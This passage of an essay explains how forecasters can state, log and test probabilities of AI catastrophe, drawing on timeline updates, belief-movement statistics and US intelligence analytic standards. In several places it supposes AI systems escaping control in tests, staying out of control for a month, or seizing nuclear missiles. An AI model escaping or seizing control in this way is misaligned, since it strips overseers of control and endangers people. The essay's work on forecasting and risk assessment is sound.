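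The August entry, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), redefines the group's forecasts so that they all assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group had never been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and its members had assumed different things. Part of the difference between April's dates and August's may therefore come from the new definition rather than a change of mind.

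The November entry, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), responds to a METR report from five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Because their August forecasts were on record, they could check how likely they had thought a speed-up that large was by November. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive, had given it less than a 4% chance. They list possible reasons for their model's mistake but reach no firm conclusion.

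Naming the evidence doesn't guarantee that readers can check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which redacted the most important evidence from their report because it was proprietary. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

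Other people disagree about the November update. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so earlier, because the companies had already described their pace. If he is right, these forecasters should log much of the change as rethinking. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks they moved the wrong way. He argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much slower progress on real work than forecasts such as *AI 2027* predicted. The group could answer him by recording in its next entry how far these data moved its forecasts and in which direction.

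### Grading an old prediction

The AI Futures Project also scores its *AI 2027* scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August they put the pace at 70% to 90%.

The two grades are not directly comparable, because in August the group dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those about test scores in mid-2025. It announced this change, and older predictions are arguably less informative about current speed. But forecasters who choose which predictions to drop can bias their grade without meaning to. The group would have done better to publish the August grade both with and without the dropped predictions.

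The blog Second Thoughts objected to the February grade, arguing that AI's help to software developers was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted and that the 65% mostly reflected things like test scores and data-centre construction. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said its starting estimate had been wrong because, when it wrote *AI 2027*, it had not seen a METR study suggesting that AI helped developers much less than they believed. It now thinks developers got about as much help in late 2025 as it had originally thought they were getting in early 2025, so on this measure the scenario seems to have barely begun. A log that overwrote the old starting estimate would have hidden the error, and grading only the rate of growth would have ignored it and made the forecast look better than it was.

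### A logged change in a probability of catastrophe

In October 2026, *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, quoted Kokotajlo's 70% probability of a catastrophe on the present course. The timeline updates don't track that figure, so a reader can't work out from them how it should have changed in November.

A large change in Ines's forecast of when advanced AI will arrive can have a much smaller effect on her probability of catastrophe. Suppose the November update made her certain that advanced AI will arrive by 2045. Her first step would rise from 70% to 100%, but her total would rise only from 10% to 13.6%. If she also thought that faster progress left people less time to learn to control AI, her total would rise further, but she would have to log that separately as a change to the second step.

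The closest equivalent for catastrophe itself is Carlsmith's change from 5% to more than 10%. He recorded it in a May 2022 note on his report, so readers see both figures together. The note leaves out much of what Ines's entries contain. "More than 10%" has no upper limit, and Carlsmith didn't revise the estimates for his six steps. He had given 40% both to the difficulty of building safe systems and to the chance that a failure leads to a permanent loss of control. Doubling either would double the total, so readers can't tell whether he had become more worried about the technology or about people's response to it.

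He discussed the reasons a year later, in his essay on predictable updating. By the averaging rule, he should have thought in 2021 that his estimate had less than a 50% chance of ever doubling, but it doubled soon afterwards. He asked whether he had received evidence alarming enough to justify that, and thought he might have, but that he might also have been wrong at the start. He had earlier admitted that 5% was too low given his own 65% probability that such systems would arrive, which suggests that rethinking accounts for a good part of the change.

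Repeated surveys are a poor substitute for a public log. The median in AI Impacts' surveys rose from 5% to 10% in a year, but different people answered each time, so the rise doesn't show that any of them changed their minds.

### Testing a log when the event never resolves

Readers can check whether the changes in a log make sense before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will happen. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. It measures uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. If a forecaster updates correctly, her expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty, so roughly, a forecaster who keeps changing her probability should be becoming more certain.

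To see why, suppose an estimate goes from *p* to *q*. Its movement minus its fall in uncertainty is:

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (1 − 2*p*)(*q* − *p*)

By the averaging rule, *q* is on average equal to *p*, so the right-hand side is on average zero.

Ines's crux passes the test. Her uncertainty at 10% is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

| | Chance | Squared change | Uncertainty afterwards | Fall in uncertainty |
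|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test succeeds, and she goes to 17% | 30% | 0.0049 | 0.1411 | −0.0511 |
| It doesn't, and she goes to 7% | 70% | 0.0009 | 0.0651 | 0.0249 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.0021 | 0.0879 | 0.0021 |

Movement and the fall in uncertainty match only on average. If the test succeeds, her estimate will move and her uncertainty will rise, so she will seem to have moved too much. If it doesn't, her uncertainty will fall by far more than her estimate moved, so she will seem to have moved too little. Neither result would mean she had made a mistake, so one short log is almost no evidence of how well she updates her estimate.

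Over many logs, the difference between the two sides is informative. Augenblick and Rabin find that excess movement suggests that people overreact to news or neglect what they already knew. Too little movement suggests that they underreact or interpret news to fit their existing beliefs. For someone whose estimate is below 50%, excess movement also means that the estimate tends to rise more than it should.

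Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, and those whose probabilities moved a lot on one question tended to do the same on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement in the odds on sporting events almost exactly matched the fall in uncertainty, once they removed rapid changes that looked like noise from trading.

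Using an experiment and data from betting and financial markets, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. News about AI is mostly weak evidence, such as test scores and resignations. A forecaster may therefore change her estimate too much each week and too little when something important happens, and the two errors could cancel out in the total.

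For a single log that starts at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin's formula gives a limit of 1.64 on total movement. A forecaster who updates correctly has less than a 5% chance of exceeding it. The limit also applies before the event is resolved, because resolution could only add movement. But Ines is unlikely to reach the limit. Each change from 10% to 25%, or back, adds only 0.0225, so she would have to make 73 of them, which would take 18 years at one a quarter.

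Augenblick and Rabin call their limits conservative, and readers can get a stricter test by choosing a band in advance and counting how often the log crosses it. An estimate of 10% has at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 25%. To return to 10%, the probability of no catastrophe must rise from 75% to 90%, which has at most an 83% chance (75/90). A round trip therefore has at most one chance in three, and three round trips have at most one in 27. If Ines names the band in 2026 and has made three round trips by 2030, readers can fairly conclude that she is reacting to mood or noise. If a critic picks the band after seeing her log, these limits don't apply, because almost any log crosses some band several times.

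Too little movement in one log proves nothing. Suppose Ines thinks the risk is the same in every year to 2050, and the years pass quietly. Her estimate should fall by about a tenth of a point each quarter until it reaches zero. The total movement would be about 0.0001, compared with an expected 0.09, even though she did everything right. She gives this outcome a 90% chance. The rest of the expected movement comes from the 10% of futures in which her estimate jumps to 100%.

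Researchers could pool many logs, but Augenblick and Rabin advise against the pooled test unless the total movement is at least 3. With changes as small as those in Ines's crux, reaching that total would take about 1,400 logs. The logs would also have to be independent, and logs about the same catastrophe aren't. In November 2026, for example, many forecasters raised their estimates of AI progress because of a single report, so pooling their logs would count the same surprise many times. A fair test would need logs on many unrelated questions.

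The test works only for probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that we can't call any sequence of changes in an expected quantity implausible unless we know how widely the quantity could vary. The same goes for median arrival dates. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that expert AGI timelines shortened in early 2025, then lengthened, then suddenly shortened again in early 2026. This looks like overreaction, but we can't prove that from a list of median years. The AI Futures Project could make its log testable by adding to each update the probability that an automated coder will arrive by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030. It already accepts the principle behind the test. When a reader asked whether its uncertainty should shrink over the next year, it answered that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily grow.

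### Accountability for reasoning and for results

In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that having to answer for a judgment makes people more self-critical only under particular conditions. People have to know they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and their audience has to be well informed and interested in accuracy, with views they don't know. People who know what the audience thinks tend to shift towards that view, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said. Lerner and Tetlock also found that people think more carefully when they answer for how they reached a judgment than when they answer for how it turned out.

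In 2017 Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues changed part of that picture when they reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament. They had randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their results, their reasoning, both or neither. All three accountable groups were more accurate than the group that wasn't accountable. Forecasters accountable for results were more accurate than those accountable for reasoning, and their lead grew over time. But those accountable for reasoning shared their knowledge more effectively, which made the people who read their explanations more accurate. The group accountable for both was more accurate than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the results group.

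The tournament's forecasters could learn from their results because its questions resolved while it was running, but Ines can't learn from the result of her 10% forecast before 2050. Readers can hold her accountable for the results of her near-term forecasts, such as her 30% for the escape test, but for the 10% they can judge only the reasoning in her log. Since she will mostly know her readers' views, she would do well to have some critics among them and to write each entry before she sees how her followers have reacted to the news.

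### How a log can mislead

The simplest way to undermine a log is to edit it secretly. Ines can guard against the suspicion that she has done so by adding new entries instead of overwriting old ones, and by keeping a copy where she can't change it, such as a public web archive or a forecasting site. Even an honest edit can confuse people. The AI Futures Project's website used to show results based on Lifland's assumptions by default, and several newspapers reported them as Kokotajlo's. The group then switched the default to Kokotajlo's and announced the change. A visitor who missed the announcement would have seen a different forecast, although neither man had changed his mind.

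A forecaster can also log honestly but selectively. If Ines goes from 10% to 17% after an alarming report and back to 10% a month later, and logs neither change, her movement appears to be zero instead of 0.0098. She can prevent this by fixing the dates of her entries in advance and making an entry even when her estimate hasn't changed. The movement test still works, because it applies between any two dates that she didn't pick after seeing her estimates. The AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates, but delayed its second-quarter update until August because it prioritized other publications. That delay seems innocent, but a log would be much less informative if the forecaster could postpone an entry whenever the news was awkward.

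Some forecasters keep a number steady to look consistent, which is harder to catch. If Ines thinks the yearly risk is constant, her 10% probability of a catastrophe by 2050 should fall to about 5% by 2038, halfway through the period. If she still says 10% then, she has in effect doubled her estimate of the yearly risk and should explain why. She could reply that her chain puts most of the danger after the arrival of advanced AI, so years without such AI needn't reduce the total much. But those years should reduce her 70% probability that it arrives by 2045, and the log should show that. Keeping a number steady for appearances is much harder when log entries give the steps as well as the total.

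Forecasters have a reason to change their estimates quietly, because public changes can bring unfavorable press coverage. When Kokotajlo moved his dates later, the Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc. reported that he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline. His group, the AI Futures Project, said it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Newspapers had also compared the year the group once thought most likely with its new median, which made the change look larger than it was.

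Carlsmith thinks embarrassment, group loyalty and concern for status do more to stop people changing their minds than a wish to be consistent with their past selves. He wants people to notice when others were wrong but not to mock them for changing. Critics could help by criticizing only unexplained changes. Forecasters can also make it easier to change their estimates by announcing beforehand what would lead them to do so, as Ines did in 2026. If METR reports a successful escape test and she moves to 17%, she can point to the entry where she said she would.

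## Judging a probability that someone else has published

Most people who come across a probability of AI catastrophe had no part in producing it. A journalist has to decide how to report it, a legislator whether to act on it, and a funder whether to pay for work on the danger. All of them can ask the forecaster for the things Ines has published, in the same order:

1. What would have to happen, by what date, and on what assumptions about AI progress and policy?
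2. How far might the figure move, and what do the ends of any range mean?
3. What steps lead to the total, and how likely is each if the earlier ones happen?
4. What evidence would change the figure, how likely is that evidence, and what would the figure be with and without it?
5. What does the same person expect in the next few years that outsiders can check?
6. What figures did the person give before, and why did they change?

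A journalist can't compare the number with any other unless it comes with an event and a date. A legislator should press hardest on the assumptions, because a low estimate may already assume that the law she is about to vote on will pass. A funder needs to see the steps behind the estimate, since the total doesn't show where money would help. Harford retells the story of a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast would not have warned them about laptops and games consoles.

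### Eight statements compared

The table applies the questions to six real statements and two invented ones. An answer counts only if the speaker gave it in the statement or report itself, and a dash marks a question left unanswered.

| Statement | Event, date, assumptions | Range | Steps | What would change it | Near-term forecasts | Earlier figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: more than 10% | All humans dead within ten years | No upper limit | – | – | – | – |
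| Hinton to the BBC: 10% is "not unreasonable" | "Doom", no date | Thinks nobody can give a sensible estimate | – | – | – | – |
| Carlsmith's report: 5% | Permanent loss of control by 2070 | About 1% to 40%, from low and high figures at every step | Six, with probabilities | No figures | – | Note of 2022 raises it to more than 10% |
| LEAP's median expert: 5% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid | A tenth of humanity dead within five years, no policy specified | Medians only | Written reasons, no steps | The pace of AI progress | Several | Recent waves covered other topics |
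| Reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book: 2.6% | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, no date | Could understand a figure near 30% | Five, with probabilities | General reasons, no dates | – | – |
| LeCun: "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", no date | – | – | – | – | – |
| Invented denial: "AI will never wipe us out" | Extinction, at any time | None, since it amounts to 0% | – | – | – | – |
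| Invented developer's rating: misalignment risk is "very low" | One AI model, no size of harm, no date | One word | Test results, no probabilities | – | – | The previous model was also "very low" |

Of the short statements, Hubinger's gives the clearest event and date, but ">10%" has no upper bound, and a range such as "10% to 20%" would have been only a few characters longer. He was speaking for himself. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that Anthropic has not officially put the probability of extinction at 10%, so a headline that attributes the figure to the company is wrong.

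Harford reports that Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", which may not be his own estimate. He could have said that while privately believing 5% or 30%. In August he had told CNN 10% to 20%, according to Scribner. Without a log of his estimates, nobody can tell whether he had become less worried or was only being polite about somebody else's number. Other published figures commit the speaker to even less. Shendruk lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at "more than 0%", which is true of the probability of almost any event.

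The LEAP survey's near-term forecasts are the easiest to check. One covers the cybercrime losses that the FBI records, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Readers can start checking those figures in 2027, although an accurate forecast of cybercrime losses is only weak evidence of good judgment about mass deaths.

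Posts and interviews will always have more dashes than reports, so a fair reader should check whether a short statement refers to a longer one. A dash is a reason to ask the speaker, not proof that the number is wrong.

### Low numbers, denials and refusals

A flat denial that AI will cause a catastrophe is a forecast of 0%, the only low estimate that no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. So a journalist can ask a denier whether he would worry if an AI managed to escape in a test. If he says that would raise his estimate to 1%, and he thinks it has a 5% chance of happening, his estimate today is at least 0.05%, a very low number that he can defend or change.

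The probability implied by LeCun's comparison depends on how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is. If he puts that at 5% by 2050 and "a lot less likely" means a tenth as likely, his figure for AI is 0.5%. That is above the 0.2% at which the cheap safety measure in an earlier example became worth taking. A reporter who asked him for the nuclear figure and a date would learn whether he disagrees with people who want cheap measures like this, or only with people who want expensive ones.

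Some low estimates do well on the questions. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI disasters ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Ines's 10% is at least twice their 2050 forecast, and above the 8.5% they give to a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. The event and dates are clear, and the forecasts of smaller disasters will resolve sooner. But "less than 5%" has the same fault as Hubinger's "more than 10%", because it could mean 4% or 0.01%.

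The question about the range matters most for low numbers, because a small doubt can change them by a large proportion. The book reviewer imagines someone with an estimate of 1% who comes to think that this figure has a 90% chance of being right, that 30% has a 2% chance, and that no risk at all has an 8% chance. That person's new estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.5%, which is 50% higher, although they still think 1% is very likely right. If Ines gave 30% the same 2% chance and otherwise kept to 10%, her estimate would rise only to 10.4%.

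People who refuse to give a probability should still say what evidence would lead them to take the danger seriously, and what governments should do until it appears. Shendruk argues that no method could rescue these estimates because there are no data to put into it, and that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. Gold objects for similar reasons. Even if they are right, both questions remain. Shendruk wants more attention for present harms and cites a database of more than 1,600 AI incidents. That may be the right priority, but it depends on a judgment about how much the larger danger matters. She also remarks that religions have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. But people can look back on such predictions only if the world has not ended, so the record could not have looked any different.

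### How a strategic speaker could pass

Harford retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* (2026) about King Louis XI of France, who planned to execute his astrologer but first asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. His forecast had a clear event and precise timing, but he made it only to stay alive.

Modern speakers have less dramatic motives for distorting an estimate. They might inflate it to win attention, funding or strict laws, or deflate it to protect a product or avoid regulation. Each of Ines's practices would catch some of these distortions.

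| Practice | What it can expose | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Event, date and assumptions | Redefining the catastrophe later, or quoting a conditional figure as the overall one | A false figure for a well-defined event |
| Range | Claiming more certainty than later estimates bear out | Holding the figure still in order to stay inside the range |
| Steps | A total that doesn't follow from the steps, or a step that few people would defend | Steps worked out backwards from the desired total |
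| Evidence named in advance | Treating every outcome as confirmation | Naming evidence that the speaker knows will never appear |
| Near-term forecasts | Exaggerating or playing down what AI will do soon | Exaggerating or playing down what happens after that |
| Log | Silent changes | Convenient changes with a plausible reason attached |

The easiest distortion to spot is a selective choice of event, date or scenario. LEAP's median expert gives a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance by 2100 if it is rapid. An industry lobbyist and a campaigner against the industry could both quote the panel accurately and give figures that differ 125-fold. The lobbyist would tend to choose extinction over mass deaths, an early deadline and a world with good policies, while the campaigner would choose the widest definition, the latest deadline and a world where nobody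 acts to reduce the risk. A reader who asks which event, date and scenario each figure refers to will find that both come from the same panel.

Distorted steps are harder to detect, and a careful liar would put the whole distortion into a step that nobody can score. For Ines, that step is her 30% for mass deaths. If she changed only that number, she could publish any total from 1.6% to 29.6%. At 84% her total would be 25%, and at 1.5% it would be 2%. The arithmetic would be right in every case. She wouldn't need to change her 30% forecast for the escape test, so her near-term record would be equally good whether she was honest, inflating or deflating.

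A strategic speaker can also choose a crux that is very unlikely to happen. A man who publishes a 2% chance of catastrophe might promise to raise it to 60% if an AI system seizes a country's nuclear missiles by the end of 2028. He gives that a 0.1% chance, so by the averaging rule his estimate will be 1.94% if it doesn't happen. He seems open-minded, but he is 99.9% sure that his estimate will fall by only 0.06 percentage points. Readers can detect this by asking how likely the evidence is, which is why the fourth question includes that probability. They could also ask one of his critics to pick the crux.

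A forecaster can mislead more effectively by lying about how likely the crux is. Someone who wants to inflate an estimate can understate the chance of an alarming event that they privately expect, so that it seems a shock when it happens. Someone who wants to deflate an estimate can overstate the chance of an alarming event that they don't expect, so that its absence seems like good news. But these events resolve soon, and the lies make the forecasts less accurate. A forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely but says 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49, which is worse than the 0.24 expected from telling the truth. One such forecast proves little, but after a few dozen the pattern would be obvious.

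### The rules that American intelligence analysts work under

Forecasters don't have to answer these questions, but intelligence analysts in the United States have to answer similar ones. After the agencies failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and misjudged Iraq's weapons in 2002, Congress ordered them to review their own analysis against common standards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, set out these standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) in 2007. Under the current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts who state a likelihood in words must use a fixed scale.

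| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 20% to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45% to 55% |
| Likely | 55% to 80% |
| Very likely | 80% to 95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to 99% |

Analysts must distinguish likelihood from confidence, which is how far they trust the basis for a judgment, and may not state both in the same sentence. For Ines, the likelihood is her 10%, and her range expresses something close to confidence. Analysts should also name indicators that would change a judgment, explain what follows if their assumptions are wrong, and state how and why a new judgment differs from earlier ones. The directive forbids them to avoid hard judgments for fear of being wrong.

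Each agency must train its analysts every year and run a programme to check their reports against the standards. ODNI does its own reviews and reports the findings to Congress. An ombudsman there hears complaints about bias or political pressure, and Congress requires an annual report on the number and themes of complaints about breaches, according to the copy of the US Code on CustomsMobile.

### What reviews of the rules found

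Analysts have had the most trouble with confidence. In a 2019 paper made public five years later, researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) complained that the directive had never defined confidence levels. Agencies used different criteria, readers found the results confusing, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The 2015 version's rule that confidence and probability belong in separate sentences did not end the confusion. The two are also hard to separate completely. As an example of nonsense, the researchers describe an analyst who says that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, and then that he has low confidence in this.

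Some analysts ignore the scale. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments estimates that a tiny percentage used the framework, because it is restrictive and cumbersome, and because the most useful work is often an email or a phone call. The writer says analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the standards and defines this as less than 30% of the time, whereas "unlikely" on the official scale means 20% to 45%.

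Reviewers may also disagree about whether a report meets the standards. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, ran what they believed was the first test of this. They gave 41 postgraduate students a simplified version of the official rating form and 27 reports on invented reasoning problems. The students' agreement was 0.29, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Another 36 students first spent up to 45 minutes in small groups, studying the form and agreeing on a rating for a sample report, and their agreement was 0.61. The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from below zero to 0.89. The second experiment also used only the reports that had caused the most disagreement in the first, and agreement on those would probably have improved somewhat by chance. Marcoci and colleagues left out the rule about explaining changes, which is the closest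 to Ines's log, and did not test whether following the standards makes judgments more accurate.

A checkable probability can still be inaccurate. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability judgments by 1,894 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Similar training might help people who publish catastrophe probabilities more than additional rules would.

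The reviews can lapse when people are busy. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) found that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps intelligence centres kept up their reviews during the pandemic, but Cyber Command, which had been reviewing its reports voluntarily, stopped in March 2020. New analysts at all four went without training in the standards. Outsiders often can't see the results of reviews either. For example, the public notice of the Defense Intelligence Agency Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2023) mentions one recommendation but doesn't disclose its content or the findings.

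The rules have nonetheless let reviewers check a judgment that may never be proved right or wrong. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) examines the judgment that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this, while the National Security Agency had "moderate" confidence. The reviewers didn't know for certain what Putin had wanted, but "high confidence" was supposed to mean good information from several sources, and the assessment emphasised only one secret report. They concluded that "moderate" was right. They also found that the writers had less than a week to produce a draft and did not explore other explanations, but judged much of the rest of the assessment sound.

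John Ratcliffe, the CIA director who ordered the review, had been a vocal Trump supporter in Congress and had long challenged the agencies' work on Russia (Stars and Stripes, 2025). In February 2026 he ordered the CIA to retract or substantially revise 19 reports for failing the standards and for political bias, according to a CIA statement quoted by the conservative site RedState (2026). A presidential advisory board had picked them out of hundreds. Trump's appointees to the board included a former Republican congressman and the wife of one of his advisers, according to The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026). The CIA's own reviewers agreed with the board, and the reports may well have been poor. But a reviewer who chooses which reports to examine can punish one side while applying every rule correctly, and so could anyone who policed AI forecasts.

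### When a developer writes "very low"

AI developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, test results and risks. When a developer rates the risk from misalignment as "very low", readers have no scale like the intelligence agencies' for interpreting the phrase. Ho (2017) explains that people assume others understand verbal probabilities as they do, when in fact interpretations vary greatly. An intelligence analyst would call Ines's 10% "very unlikely", while the developer may have meant one in a million by "very low".

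A low risk rating for one model is also compatible with a high estimate for AI as a whole. Hubinger can hold both views because he is worried about systems that don't exist yet. Many small risks can also add up. If "very low" means 0.1% per model, developers release a hundred models, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

A developer could fix most of this in a paragraph. It could state the size of harm and the period, attach a number or a band to "very low", and give its confidence in a separate sentence. It could then compare the model with the previous one and say what test result would have raised the rating. The intelligence agencies' scale is too coarse for this, because it stops at 1% and a 0.9% risk from a single model would be alarming. Developers would need bands such as 0.01% to 0.1%. They may resist giving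 numbers, because numbers make it easier to hold a speaker to account. Ho reports that some in the legal world prefer vague definitions of "reasonable doubt" to a figure such as 90% partly for that reason.

### What the full procedure costs

In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the median participant spent 31 hours in one camp and 80 in the other, mostly on cruxes and discussion. Ines would probably need a week or two to do everything in this guide properly, and a few hours for each log entry. That much work is reasonable for someone who wants to influence a law, but not for a researcher answering a casual question.

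A careful statement is also less likely to be repeated in full. Hubinger gave his estimate in one short sentence, and people who repeated it still dropped his "more than" and his deadline. Few newspapers would print six answers, so the sentence people quote has to contain the most important parts.

A page of figures can also look more scientific than it is. Ines's 1.6% for other routes suggests a precision she doesn't have, and some readers will take her decimals as proof of expertise. She can round the total, show decimals only in the working, and put her range beside the total wherever she states it.

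The most serious drawback is that critics may punish only the people who answer. Ines's full statement gives them about twenty figures to attack, while someone who says "AI will never wipe us out" gives them one, a probability of zero, which few people think of as a figure. If careful forecasters get most of the criticism, others will learn to be vague. Readers can counter this by pointing out what a forecast leaves out. A journalist can write "he gave no date" after a denial as well as after a warning. A legislator can send the same six questions to every witness before a hearing, and a funder can ask for answers from both applicants who call the risk negligible and those who call it huge.

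### A minimum version and a full version

For an interview or a post, the minimum is the event, the date, a single figure and how far it might move. Ines could say:

> I think there's a 10% chance that AI will directly kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and I could easily be at 5% or 25% two years from now.

The sentence leaves out the five-year period and her assumptions about progress and policy. But it is unlikely to be mistaken for a forecast of extinction, and an editor who cuts it after "2050" still leaves the event, the date and the central figure. Her rival can use the same form, giving 0.1% and adding that he would be surprised to be above 0.5% in two years. The sentence takes a few seconds to say, so anyone on either side who has a number has little excuse for leaving out the rest.

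If Ines is writing a report or asking for a law or a grant, she should publish the full version and link to it from the short one. She also has to add a figure that assumes a particular policy, to meet Yudkowsky's objection, and disclose her interests, because ICD 203 asks analysts to describe the motives and possible bias of their sources.

| Item | What Ines publishes in October 2026 |
|---|---|
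| Event and date | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of some five-year period ending by 31 December 2050, with a note defining "directly" |
| Estimate | 10%, allowing for the progress and policies she expects; 4% if the major powers enforce a treaty from 2030 that limits the training of the most powerful models |
| Range | A 90% chance that her estimate on 31 December 2028 will be between 5% and 25% |
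| Steps | Advanced AI by 2045, 70%; loss of control, 40%; mass deaths after that, 30%; other routes, 1.6% in total |
| What would change it | A 30% chance of a successful escape test by the end of 2028, which would take her to 17%; otherwise 7% |
| Near-term forecasts | One AI-caused event kills at least 1,000 people by the end of 2035, 30%; at least a million, 5%. An AI system stays out of control for over a month by then, 25% if the escape test succeeds and 8% if it doesn't |
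| Log | An entry every 30 June and 31 December, and another when the escape test is settled, with all old entries kept |
| Interests | Her employer, her funders and the policies she campaigns for |

All of this fits on one page. Her rival's page would have the same eight rows, so a reader could compare the two in a few minutes and see whether she and her rival disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, whether people will lose control of it, or what it would do if that happened.
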